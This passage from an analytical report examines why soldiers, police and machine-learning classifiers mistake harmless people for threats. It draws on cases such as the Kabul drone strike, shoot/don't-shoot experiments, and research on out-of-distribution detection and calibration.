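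Both sides may have been honest, because the security team could have sent warnings that the fishermen didn't notice. A helmsman watching the water ahead may miss a laser in daylight, and over a loud engine he may not hear shots or know that they concern him. Both sides may also have been honest about the boat's course, since a boat hurrying to get clear of a large ship by passing ahead of it is on a collision course until it has passed.

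Fishing crews also approach ships on purpose. The JMIC's *Seasonal Fishing in GOA, BAM and the Red Sea* (2025), an advisory from a naval information center in Bahrain, explains that some skiffs near Yemen follow large ships because the wake brings up small fish, which attract tuna. Tuna fishing in the Gulf of Aden peaks from November to March, and the skiffs often work in groups. The center asks ships' guards to treat all this as normal. It adds that many people in small boats carry weapons for protection, so a visible rifle is weaker evidence of hostility there than off most coasts. No source attributes the approach off Dubai to tuna fishing, and it happened in a different sea and in July.

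Two weeks before the Rappahannock shooting, three organizations that monitor piracy tried to calm ships' crews in the waters around the Horn of Africa. Most of the small-boat approaches that crews had recently reported had nothing to do with piracy, according to the Joint statement by UKMTO, NATO Shipping Centre and the Maritime Security Centre (2012). Those boats were fishing, trading, smuggling or just passing. A smuggler with no intention of attacking anyone still has reasons to travel fast and ignore the radio.

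In December 2025 a merchant ship reported that small craft had attacked it 15 nautical miles west of Yemen. Its guards and the people in the boats had exchanged fire, and the boats had retreated. After further reports, JMIC (2025) concluded that the guards and local fishermen had apparently misunderstood each other. Steamship Mutual's *Seasonal fishing in GoA BAM and Red Sea* (2025), a shipping insurer's notice, describes the event as guards firing on fishermen. Without the follow-up, the boats' return fire and retreat would have looked like proof of a failed raid. A program trained on the first report would have had another fishing boat labeled as hostile in its training data.

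### Drivers at checkpoints in Iraq

On March 29, 2003, a bomber in a taxi killed four American soldiers at a checkpoint near Najaf, Iraq. Two days later, soldiers at another checkpoint in the area fired on a vehicle full of women and children that had not stopped. U.S. Central Command counted seven dead and said the soldiers had fired warning shots first. A Washington Post reporter with the unit counted ten dead, and he heard the captain shout at a platoon leader for not firing a warning shot soon enough.

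Using American military logs that WikiLeaks published in 2010, journalists counted nearly 700 civilians killed between 2004 and 2009 when soldiers fired on people who came too close to checkpoints, patrols or convoys. Soldiers wrote the logs, so the count includes only deaths that they noticed and recorded as civilian.

In the best-known case, on March 4, 2005, American soldiers near Baghdad's airport fired on a car carrying Giuliana Sgrena, an Italian journalist whom kidnappers had just released. They wounded her and killed Nicola Calipari, the intelligence officer who had secured her release. Both governments investigated. The American investigators concluded that the soldiers had used a spotlight, a laser and warning shots, and had followed their rules of engagement. The Italian investigators objected that there had been no signs to warn drivers of the checkpoint.

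Each of these warnings depends on what the driver already knows. A raised fist means "halt" in American military signals, but most civilians have never learned that. At night, the glare of a spotlight can hide the soldiers and the checkpoint from the driver. Warning shots are the most dangerous of these signals to misunderstand. A driver who hears gunfire and cannot tell where it comes from may speed up to get away, which looks to the soldiers like a bomber starting his final run.

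### Eight hours over Kabul

Watching for longer does not always prevent a mistake. On August 29, 2021, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around Kabul for eight hours before one of them destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organization. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days earlier, a bomber at the city's airport had killed 13 American service members and more than 100 civilians.

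General Kenneth McKenzie explained the error in a briefing for U.S. Central Command (2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about coming attacks, and several mentioned a white Corolla. They flew as many as six drones over a compound they associated with ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. When a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m., they followed it.

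| Time | What the drones recorded | How it looked to the strike team | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Car stops at the compound and the men receive a bag | Contact with planners; the airport bomber had used a computer bag | Ahmadi's boss handed him a laptop |
| 11:19 | Men unload bags and jugs | A new report had an ISIS-K leader dropping off supplies at about this time | They were at the aid organization's office |
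| 2:00–3:47 | Men load the trunk | Explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| 4:51 | Car backs into a courtyard three kilometers from the airport and a man walks up | A bomber near his target, with an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home |

Two of the explanations in the table come from Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*, which notes that Ahmadi's house had an unreliable water supply. The analysts took the "careful handling and size" of the packages as a sign of explosives and considered the car's route erratic, according to ScheerPost's *Pentagon Doc Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed* (2023), which relays a New York Times analysis of a partly censored military report. People tend to be careful with large, full water containers in a car, and a driver who collects colleagues, stops at offices and drops people off one by one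 will take an erratic route.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, attributed the error largely to confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*, he traces it to the first step, which linked the intelligence to "that house and that car", a link that everything afterward depended on.

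The type of car was weak evidence by itself, because the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan. Suppose Kabul had 100,000 cars, a tenth of them white Corollas, and one car carried a bomb. Even if that car was certain to be a white Corolla, the chance that a given white Corolla carried the bomb would be only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 for any car. Nearly all the remaining evidence had to come from the stop at the compound.

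It is unclear how good that lead was. McKenzie insisted that the compound belonged to ISIS-K because fighters launched rockets from it the next day. Later in the same briefing he placed the launch "near" the compound, which is a very different claim in a crowded city. Said found that the link to a specific house had probably failed. According to The Intercept (2021), he also acknowledged that the Americans never tracked the Corolla that the intelligence was actually about.

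McKenzie said that the strike, which followed eight hours of surveillance, "was not a rushed strike", but also that his forces had lacked the time to study the pattern of life around the target. The two statements are hard to reconcile. Any surveillance system that watches one person for a long time, without knowing what is normal, can mistake innocent acts for hostile ones. Suppose that each hour of an ordinary working day has an independent 20% chance of including something that could pass for preparing an attack. Over eight hours, the chance of at least one such event is 83%. A watcher who notes only the suspicious hours will eventually suspect almost anyone. Comparing the whole day with the days of other drivers avoids this error, but the strike team had not watched other drivers as closely, which McKenzie attributed to limited resources.

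The team also missed evidence on its screens. It reported two adult men at the house, but footage from two minutes before the launch also shows a child, whom nobody noticed in real time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. The drone operators and the team that ordered the strike could not easily compare impressions, since the support staff could add context only through a secure text chat.

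The strike caused a much larger fireball than the missile alone should have, which convinced the team that the car had held explosives. Analysts later decided that the most likely source was a propane tank behind the car. For more than two weeks, senior officers defended the strike as valid. Said found no violation of law and no negligence. He recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better information sharing and better checks for civilians.

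### The acts that recur

Four kinds of behavior account for most of the suspicion in these cases.

| Act | Where people misread it | Why harmless people do it |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching | Flight 655, the boat off Dubai, cars at Iraqi checkpoints | The armed force is on or beside their usual route, or they want to get past it |
| Not answering | The same three cases | They do not receive the warning, do not understand it, or do not know that it is for them |
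| Carrying something | Ahmadi's water and laptop, armed fishermen near Yemen | Objects for work, home or protection resemble weapons or are weapons |
| Visiting a suspect place | Ahmadi's stop at the compound, Flight 655's departure from a shared airfield | Other people use the place too |

Approaching a warship or a group of soldiers is weak evidence of hostile intent when the ship sits under an airway or the soldiers block a main road, because nearly everyone there approaches. It is strongest as evidence in open water or empty desert, where few people have a reason to come near. A program that learned how much weight to give an approach in open water or desert would overrate it under an airway or at a roadblock.

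Silence is easy to overrate as a sign of hostility because a harmless person must receive a warning, understand it and respond in time. If each step has a 70% chance of success if the previous one succeeds, only about 34% of harmless people will respond, and 66% will seem to ignore the warning. If 90% of attackers also ignore it, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.66, so silence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1.4. Ten unanswered warnings on a frequency the pilot cannot hear are still one piece of evidence, but a program that counted them separately would multiply the odds by about 23.

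How suspicious a place or object seems depends on how precisely the observer can identify it. A drone camera can show that a man is carrying a container but not what is in it. An intelligence report may identify the right neighborhood but the wrong house. In Kabul, both kinds of uncertainty applied to the same car, and the team used its beliefs about the places to interpret the objects, and vice versa.

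These cases cannot show how often such errors happen, because they include only false alarms that killed people and drew attention. They leave out the far larger number of boats, planes and cars that crews watched and left alone, and the attacks that the same cues helped to stop. Someone who studied only misses, such as the attacks on USS Stark and USS Cole, would find crews that held their fire too long and might conclude that the threshold for firing should be lower. To measure how often people make each kind of error, researchers need trials in which they know beforehand which targets are hostile.

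## What do friend-or-foe experiments show about human error?

In friend-or-foe experiments, researchers know which targets are hostile. The participants in the experiments below worked without an automated aid.

### Uncertain cues

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, tested 30 people, mostly staff and students at a Canadian defense laboratory, on a modified version of the shooting game Unreal Tournament. Each played a soldier watching a street from a fixed position as figures appeared one at a time, and had to shoot enemies and spare friends. Friends wore green Canadian camouflage, carried a C7 rifle and moved away from the player. Enemies wore olive, carried an AK-47 and moved closer. A fourth, less noticeable cue was whether the figure paused on its way.

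Each player went through ten blocks, each with ten friends and ten enemies. In the first and last blocks, every figure had the standard cues of its own side. In each of the other eight, two figures on one side carried one cue from the other side, such as two friends in olive. On average, the players shot more than 80% of the enemies in every block, but also 15% to 25% of the friends. These rates imply a d′ of at least 1.5.

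To measure the threshold, Bryant and Smith used a quantity called c:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

It is zero when the threshold lies midway between the peaks of the two bell curves, negative when a person is more willing to shoot, and positive when they are less willing.

Bryant and Smith concluded that players' threshold for shooting changed but their sensitivity did not. According to their abstract, players lowered the threshold slightly when enemies carried uncertain cues and raised it much more when friends did. That would suggest the players considered shooting a friend worse than sparing an enemy, and became more careful once they learned that friends could look like enemies.

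Bryant and Smith interpreted a positive c as readiness to shoot, but under their own formula it means reluctance, so their numbers support the opposite conclusion. With c read correctly, players were readier to shoot in three of the four blocks with unusual friends and more reluctant in three of the four with unusual enemies. The two exceptions are the blocks that varied the pause, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of which side normally paused. The corrected reading fits the project's final report, Bryant's *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009), which describes more false alarms when friends had enemy-like cues and fewer hits when enemies had friend-like ones.

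Even the corrected shifts may reveal nothing about how people weigh the two errors. Suppose a player always shoots 85% of the figures that look like enemies and 15% of those that look like friends. Changing the figures is then enough to change the measurements:

| Block | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All figures standard | 85% | 15% | 2.1 | 0 |
| Two of ten friends look like enemies | 85% | 29% | 1.6 | −0.24 |
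| Two of ten enemies look like friends | 71% | 15% | 1.6 | +0.24 |

The measured threshold (c) moves in the same directions as in Bryant and Smith's data, although the player's rule never changes. Sensitivity should also fall, but they found no significant change in it. However, the test result they printed for sensitivity is identical to the one for false alarms, which looks like a copying error. The shifts they found in c were small, and no block differed reliably from the first.

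An experiment with soldiers gives better evidence of a moving threshold. In *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty* (Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues, 2024), 79 male US soldiers had to tell friends from enemies in virtual reality by their camouflage alone. Some figures wore a clear pattern, and others wore a blend, such as 65% of their own side's pattern and 35% of the other's. Overall, d′ was between 1.1 and 1.4.

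With the 65% blends, the soldiers shot about 28% of friends, compared with 12% when the patterns were clear. The blending affected both sides equally, so with an unchanged threshold they should also have missed more enemies. Instead they shot slightly more of them, 79% compared with 73%. These averages give a c of about +0.3 for clear patterns and −0.1 for blended ones, so the soldiers leaned toward shooting when it was hard to tell friend from enemy. They may have considered a miss the worse error, or they may have expected more enemies than friends. Either belief would lower the threshold, so the shooting rates alone can't distinguish between them.

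### Shooting the unarmed

Adam Biggs and colleagues, several of them at US Navy medical research units, have studied who shoots the wrong person and why. In Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues' *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* (2021), 24 trainees on a close-combat course cleared a building using painful but non-lethal training ammunition. They met three role players: an armed attacker, an unarmed person who acted aggressively and one who stayed passive.

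Before the training, all 24 trainees shot the attacker, six shot the aggressive unarmed person and two shot the passive one. That is eight false alarms in 48 chances, or 17%. In a group this small, the difference between six and two could be due to chance. Because every trainee shot the attacker, d′ and c have no finite value here. The unarmed role players had instructions to obey every command, so the aggressive one showed signs of being harmless as well as signs of being dangerous. After the training, the trainees were less likely to shoot an unarmed person.

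People may make some of these errors because they fail to hold their fire, rather than because they misidentify the target. Inhibitory control is the ability to hold back or cancel an action, and psychologists measure it with tasks such as pressing a button quickly unless a stop signal appears. In *The role of inhibitory control in shoot/don't-shoot decisions*, Biggs and Pettijohn (2022) tested people on a set of these tasks and then on military shooting simulations with realistic weapons. People who were worse at stopping were more likely to hit someone they should have spared, even after accounting for marksmanship and the number of shots fired. People who responded faster fired more rounds.

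Signal detection theory does not separate such slips from misidentifications. Shooting someone who is holding a phone is a false alarm whether the shooter mistook the phone for a gun or recognized it a moment too late. Such slips may also be hard to train away. A randomized trial, *Can cognitive training capitalise on near transfer effects?*, found only limited evidence that online practice at stopping a response carries over to other tasks.

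People's actions can also differ from their own assessment of the threat. Biggs, Pettijohn and Gardony (2021), in *When the response does not match the threat*, asked participants to rate how threatening a person looked and, in other tasks, to decide whether to shoot. Posture and the presence of a weapon drove the ratings. The ratings predicted shooting very well across the full set of images, but poorly in ambiguous cases. Participants seemed to add rules of their own for those cases, though the experiment did not identify them.

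### Less time, less evidence

Time pressure makes people settle for less evidence. Biggs, Pettijohn and Sherwood showed this in *How speed impacts threat assessment in lethal force decisions* (2023) using drift-diffusion modeling, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts at a point that reflects any prior leaning and drifts toward "shoot" or "don't shoot" at a speed that depends on how strong the evidence seems. The person responds when the total reaches one of two boundaries. Researchers estimate the starting point, drift speed and boundaries from people's choices and response times. As Johnson, Cesario and Pleskac explain in *How Prior Information and Police Experience Impact Decisions to Shoot* (2018), this lets researchers separate a prior leaning from a biased reading of the evidence, whereas signal detection theory combines the two into one threshold.

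When Biggs and colleagues hurried their participants, the boundaries moved closer to the starting point, but the starting point and the rate at which evidence built up did not change. Hurried participants therefore needed less evidence for either answer, rather than becoming more inclined to shoot. In the simplest version of the model, with no initial bias toward either answer, halving the distance to both boundaries would raise a 10% error rate to 25%, with misses rising as much as false alarms. In signal detection terms, this effect of haste looks like a loss of sensitivity.

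People may not notice how little they have seen. In a second experiment, participants saw images for as little as 30 milliseconds and still rated the threat confidently. Their ratings hardly depended on how long they had looked.

### Cues that the trainers left behind

Shooters also learn cues that nobody meant to teach them. Practice targets that show a hostile person often have printed scoring rings, and reused ones have bullet holes. Harmless targets have neither, because nobody is supposed to shoot them. In *How unintentional cues can bias threat assessments during shoot/don't-shoot simulations* (2021), Biggs, Pistone and colleagues showed participants images of people pointing guns and people holding cell phones. When only the hostile images had rings or holes, participants learned to use these marks to tell the two kinds of image apart. When both kinds had them, the marks had no effect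 on response times.

Biggs and colleagues recommend adding scoring rings and holes to harmless targets too. Otherwise, a trainee's score partly measures skill at spotting used targets by marks that real attackers don't have.

### Being told what to expect

A warning before an encounter can change how soldiers judge the people they meet. In an experiment that Bryant summarizes, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether the soldiers they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. Before each block of 12 encounters, they read a short text that did or did not describe a general threat. After reading about a threat, they reported more soldiers as hostile and made marginally more false alarms, but their hit rate did not change significantly. This pattern is consistent with a slightly lower threshold for judging someone hostile, though the evidence is weak, and police experiments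 with threatening briefings have not always found an effect.

A specific warning had a much larger effect on police. In Paul Taylor's *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), 306 officers entered a firearms simulator after hearing a dispatch call about a possible trespasser. The man they met quickly pulled a cell phone from his pocket. *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), a university press release, gives the results:

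| What the officers heard about the man | Share who shot him |
|---|---|
| A description only | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

If the updates changed only the threshold, the false update lowered it by about 0.9 standard deviations and the correct one raised it by about 1.0. The man always held a phone, so these results contain no hits and cannot show whether sensitivity also changed.

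Officers can reasonably use such a message, because if reports of guns are usually correct, one should raise the odds that a man is armed. But Taylor attributes the errors to confirmation bias, in which the message also changes how officers interpret the man's movements. If he is right, the officers counted the report twice, once when they estimated the odds that the man was armed and again when they interpreted his hand coming out of his pocket as an armed man's movement.

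Drift-diffusion modeling could test this, because the first effect would shift the starting point, or initial leaning, and the second would change the drift, or how evidence accumulates. Research on race shows that bias can occur in the drift alone. In *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator*, 659 Milwaukee officers were more likely to mistakenly shoot unarmed Black suspects than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspects did not behave antagonistically. In the fitted model, this difference came from how officers accumulated evidence, with no initial bias toward shooting. Briefings about weapons may affect decisions differently, but asking people to start with an open mind would not correct a bias of this kind.

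### How far the results carry over

Enemies are far more common in these tasks than in most real encounters. Half of the figures in the Canadian experiment were enemies, and the players knew it. *Experimental sleep loss, racial bias, and the decision criterion to shoot* describes a widely used police task in which half of the men carry guns and participants have 630 milliseconds to respond. A drill in *Examining cognition in action* has 25 targets that participants should shoot and five they should not, so a participant who fired every time would be right in 83% of trials.

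If soldiers kept the same threshold where enemies are rare, most of the people they shot would be harmless, just as most alarms in the strait were false. Real soldiers would probably adjust it. *Decision support improves information integration and criterion placement* (McCarley, Knight and Fletcher, 2024) treats adjusting the threshold to the base rate as part of identifying military contacts. A false-alarm rate measured in the laboratory therefore predicts the rate in the field poorly. Measured sensitivity should carry over better if the evidence in the field is equally good.

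The tasks also involve little danger, and researchers have struggled to add any. In one of their two sessions, Cantelon and colleagues gave soldiers an electric shock for each mistake. Heart rates rose during the shooting task, but the soldiers reported no more anxiety than in the session without shocks, and neither d′ nor the threshold changed significantly. In earlier experiments with shocks, people had been readier to shoot. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), in *Training Strategies to Mitigate Expectancy-Induced Response Bias in Combat Identification*, doubt that a simulation can reproduce the expectations and stress of a battlefield. Real danger could shift the threshold in either direction, since fear for one's life may lower it while fear of killing a civilian may raise it.

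The choice in these experiments is simpler than a real one. In the usual police task, participants should shoot anyone holding a gun and no one else. *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot* points out that real officers must keep reassessing the threat, and that a gun is only one factor. Simulations in which the threat can change may give different results. In *Heart rate of fire*, false alarms occurred in about 20% of the scenarios in which people stayed hostile or harmless throughout, but in 6% of those in which someone's hostility changed. Participants may have been more careful when they had to keep watching, though the scenarios probably differed in other ways too.

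The largest gap in these experiments is that few include harmless behavior that looks hostile. Most of the tasks test whether people can see what someone is wearing or holding. *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*, a review of eye-tracking studies, finds that accurate decisions are associated with looking efficiently at the object in the suspect's hand. But looking harder at a fisherman who is racing to protect his nets may not reveal why he is racing. The Canadian experiment had no civilians, and it defined movement toward the player as a sign of an enemy. The aggressive unarmed role player comes closest to a harmless person who looks hostile, but trainees could recognize his behavior as aggression. None of these experiments measures how people judge a harmless custom they have never seen.

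### Software trained on human judgments

A program that learns from human decisions is also influenced by the conditions under which people made them. Suppose a developer asks a large panel of officers to label Taylor's video. If they hear only the description, 28% call the man a threat, and the majority label is "harmless". If they hear the false report about a gun, 62% call him a threat, and the majority label is "hostile". Adding officers makes each result more certain but doesn't correct the second one, because averaging removes only the errors that people make independently.

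A model trained on threat ratings would learn mostly about posture and weapons, while one trained on decisions to shoot would also pick up errors from slips and haste, and the personal rules people use in ambiguous cases. Developers can reduce these problems by collecting labels without a time limit or a briefing, and by asking for a degree of threat instead of a yes or no. They can then set the threshold to suit the waters where the system will operate. These steps do not help if the labelers share a mistaken belief about what an attacker looks like.

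Reports written after a fight also depend on memory, which can be wrong. In a separate exercise on the close-combat course, pairs of trainees fired training rounds at each other, and Biggs and colleagues compared their memories with the record. The exercise lasted 28 minutes on average, but the trainees' estimates immediately afterward were about 13 minutes too short. Trainees were hit an average of 69 times and underestimated the number by about 43. A developer can replace remembered times and distances with sensor recordings, but the person who fired often has to explain why a target looked hostile.

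## What does a classifier do with harmless behavior it has not seen before?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of labels. It will assign one of those labels even to behavior missing from its training data, such as a fishing custom that nobody recorded, and often with high confidence. Careful labeling improves how it classifies the kinds of cases in that data, but it cannot help with the unrecorded custom.

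### Why every boat gets a label

Most classifiers compute a raw score for each label and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. With two labels, where h is the raw score for "hostile" and b the raw score for "harmless", the formula is:

P(hostile) = exp(h) / (exp(h) + exp(b))

Here exp(h) means 2.718 raised to the power h. The probabilities of the two labels always add up to 100%, so the classifier cannot output "neither".

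For example, a model might use only speed. Its training data contain equal numbers of harmless boats, which average 15 knots, and attackers, which average 25, with a standard deviation of 5 knots in each group. The model that fits these data best sets b to 0 and h to 0.4 × (speed − 20). A fisherman racing at 26 knots to protect his nets gets an h of 2.4. Since exp(2.4) is about 11, his estimated probability of being hostile is 11 / (11 + 1), or 92%. A racing boat at 50 knots gets an h of 12 and a probability above 99.99%.

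The training data contain nothing like the racing boat, which is five standard deviations faster than the average attacker. Yet the model gives it a higher probability of being an attacker than it gives almost any real attacker. Training only determined where the line between the two groups lies. The formula assigns more confidence to boats farther from that line, even where the data include no boats. Neural networks with thousands of inputs can fail in the same way, but nobody can see the problem on a simple graph.

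Softmax also hides the fact that both scores are low, because it depends only on the difference between them. A boat with raw scores of 1 for "hostile" and −1 for "harmless" gets an 88% probability of being hostile. So does a boat with scores of −7 and −9, although both labels fit it very badly. A sigmoid output avoids this by computing each label's probability from that label's score alone. It would give the first boat 73% for "hostile" and 27% for "harmless", and the second boat less than 0.1% for each. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy* (Li and Shelhamer, 2026) proposes sigmoid outputs as a baseline for studying how well models reject unknown classes. Sigmoid outputs help only if unfamiliar inputs lower both scores. The 50-knot boat would still be classified as hostile with high confidence, because its "hostile" score keeps rising with speed.

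Software that works from images has to find an object before it can label it, so it can also fail by missing the object. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindMeIfYouCan* that object detectors usually assume a fixed list of classes, and that the standard tests don't show when a detector misses an unknown object. Missing a fishing boat causes no false alarm, but a crew that relies on the display can't take the boat into account when judging whom a shot might hit.

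### Unfamiliar boats and lookalikes

The classifier labels both the racing boat and the fisherman "hostile", but only the mistake about the racing boat is easy to catch with an additional check. Such a check could flag any boat whose speed is more than three standard deviations from the average of the nearer group.

| Boat | Probability hostile | Distance from nearer average | Result of the check |
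|---|---|---|---|
| Racing boat, 50 knots | Over 99.99% | 5 standard deviations | Flagged as unfamiliar |
| Fisherman, 26 knots | 92% | 0.2 standard deviations | Passed as familiar |

The fisherman is a harmless lookalike whose speed is typical of an attacker, so the check passes him and the model classifies him as hostile. Tightening the check doesn't solve this, because a cut-off strict enough to flag him would also flag more than 80% of the real attackers, and the flag would then carry very little information.

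Researchers make a similar distinction when they test detectors for out-of-distribution cases. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) describes "near" cases as unseen classes that resemble the known ones in meaning, and "far" cases as data with substantially different content. For a detector trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, other animals would be near cases and handwritten digits would be far cases.

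The fisherman can be even harder to classify than a near case, because his data may overlap completely with an attacker's. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call detection under such overlap "adjacent" detection and prove that the overlap can never be ruled out in a real system. They also prove that some detectors that learn without labels, as anomaly detectors for ship tracks usually do, must fail at this task.

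When the input has two independent parts, such as a boat's movement and its cargo, a network that learns to predict the boat's next position needs only the movement. If training compresses the input as far as the task allows, the network's internal summary contains no information about the cargo, written I(cargo; summary) = 0. A detector that uses this summary therefore cannot respond to fishing nets, however unusual they are. Selecting training boats by their cargo wouldn't help, because it leaves the movement data unchanged.

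Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learned from pictures of faces without labels. When they used it to look for unfamiliar facial expressions, it did not respond strongly to the eyebrows or mouth. Real inputs rarely divide into fully independent parts, and training rarely compresses them perfectly, so failure is less certain in practice than in the proof. But a small amount of relevant information is not enough either. Fano's inequality, which they use for this case, sets a minimum error rate for any classifier, including one that learned from labels. With two labels it becomes:

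H(error rate) ≥ H(label) − I(evidence; label)

H measures uncertainty in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Suppose half of the fast-approaching boats are attackers, so the label carries one bit of uncertainty. If a boat's track supplies 0.1 bit of information about whether it is an attacker, 0.9 bits of uncertainty remain. H(error rate) is then at least 0.9, so even the best possible classifier gets at least 32% of these boats wrong. A larger network or more recorded tracks would not lower that limit, but another kind of evidence, such as a camera view of fishing nets, might.

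### How well detectors notice the unfamiliar

The simplest unfamiliarity score is 1 minus the largest softmax probability. It relies on unknown inputs getting low probabilities. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that models wrongly give some images high confidence, and that the range of possible unknown inputs is too large to learn. The racing boat, for example, has a score of almost zero, so the detector would wrongly rank it among the most familiar boats.

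Other detectors measure how far an input is from the training data, usually in the network's internal representation rather than in raw quantities like speed. The Mahalanobis distance counts standard deviations from the training average, adjusting for features that vary together. Nearest-neighbor scoring measures the distance to the most similar training examples. Newer detectors use models with broader training. Some compare an image with the names of the known labels and with "negative" texts that name other things. Others measure how a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, responds to the image.

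Two figures summarize the results. AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar case gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The pass rate is the share of unfamiliar cases that a detector accepts as familiar when its cut-off accepts 95% of the familiar ones. (The technical name for the pass rate is FPR95.) *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) gives both for a detector of the text-comparing kind:

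| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Type | AUROC | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, photographs of 1,000 classes | SSB-hard, similar classes | Near | 0.80 | 70% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, other similar classes | Near | 0.84 | 61% |
| ImageNet | OpenImage-O, varied photographs | Far | 0.94 | 32% |
| ImageNet | Surface textures | Far | 0.97 | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten classes | CIFAR-100, other classes | Near | 0.92 | 37% |
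| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | Far | 1.00 | 0% |

Pass rates of 60% to 70% would make the detector a weak safeguard at sea. Out of 1,000 familiar boats and 20 near cases, it would flag 50 of the familiar boats and about 7 of the near cases. The other 13 or so near cases would go on to the classifier without a warning.

Other recent detectors show a similar gap. The diffusion-based method in *DUO* (2026) reaches an average AUROC of 0.835 on near cases, compared with 0.794 for a rival method. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, the method in *OODD* (2025) raises the AUROC for far cases from 0.82 to 0.94, but it is only comparable with other methods on near cases, whose scores "overlap considerably" with those of familiar images. Near cases are easier to detect if the training data includes some of them. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes a method that also learns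 from an unlabeled mixture in which 10% of the images come from the unfamiliar classes. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, its AUROC is 0.96 and its pass rate is 25%. A navy could do the equivalent by recording the local boats beforehand, but it would need to know where the ship will go.

A good result on one collection of images is weak evidence of a good result on another. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) tests three vision-language models, which link pictures with text, on the same unfamiliar photographs. With pet pictures as the familiar set, the models accepted between 2% and 15% of the unfamiliar photographs as familiar, depending on the model. With satellite images of land as the familiar set, they accepted about 99% or more. The models were probably unsure even about the satellite images, so a cut-off that accepted 95% of those accepted almost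 anything. An adjusted score reduced the satellite acceptance rates to between 11% and 59%, but for one set of ordinary photographs, the same adjustment increased the share of unfamiliar images accepted.

Bad results can also come from a flawed test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a document detector with an AUROC of 0.326, which is worse than guessing. The data that defined what was familiar had included the class that was meant to be unfamiliar. When the researchers removed that class, its AUROC rose to 0.911. They checked 24 standard pairs of datasets and concluded that the usual way of building these tests does not cause the problem, so this flaw probably doesn't explain the gap between near and far cases. But a military dataset could easily contain the same flaw. If the training data include fishing boats labeled "hostile", as could have happened after the mistaken attack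 report off Yemen, the detector will classify similar boats as familiar.

Nearly all these figures come from photographs of objects. Public radar recognition datasets also exist, such as MSTAR and SAMPLE, which *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) cites. They contain radar images of vehicles, so they can test whether a detector flags an unfamiliar vehicle, but not whether it flags an unfamiliar civilian custom. The photographs are also an easier test than harmless lookalikes would be, because an unfamiliar animal looks different from the familiar ones, while the fisherman's track may be identical to an attacker's.

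### When the probabilities stop being right

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. If it gives 100 boats a 92% probability of being hostile, about 92 of them are. The speed model is perfectly calibrated for boats like those in its training data. The table shows how it performs when conditions change.

| Change since training | Boat | Model's probability | Correct probability |
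|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 knots | 92% | 92% |
| Attackers fall from 1 in 2 boats to 1 in 100 | 26 knots | 92% | 10% |
| In tuna season, harmless boats go 26 knots five times as often | 26 knots | 92% | 69% |
| Attackers slow down to match harmless boats | 15 knots | 12% | 50% |

Only the change in the base rate is easy to correct. The likelihood ratio of 11 for a 26-knot boat still holds, so a navy that knows the new base rate can multiply the new starting odds by 11. In tuna season the ratio falls to about 2.2, and the navy needs new recordings of harmless boats to measure it. After a change in tactics, the navy needs recordings of the new attacks, which it can get only when it is attacked. A change in tactics also makes the model underestimate the danger, so a drop in calibration can cause misses as well as false alarms.

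Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, give the example of a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. They add that varied training data may not be enough. If developers test a system only in temperate Europe and keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics even though its training data included tropical scenes. A model can also become less accurate over time. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, note that armies change their uniforms during a war and that legal definitions can change. Both papers argue from how such models work in general, and neither measures the loss of calibration in a fielded weapon.

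Users may not notice the change, because the model keeps producing confident probabilities in the same format. To check those probabilities, a navy has to find out which boats were hostile. A fisherman who turns away after a warning shot leaves no proof that he was harmless, and a commander may count him as an attacker who was deterred.

Some software adjusts itself to new data as they arrive. Li and Shelhamer tested four such methods on images with blur, noise and similar corruptions, mixed with images from unknown classes. The methods had trouble recognizing the known classes while rejecting the unknown ones. They also used some of the unknown images to update themselves. A ship's system that adjusted itself to haze in this way could mistake an unfamiliar kind of fishing boat for a blurry attacker and update itself on that mistake.

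### Two simulations with language models

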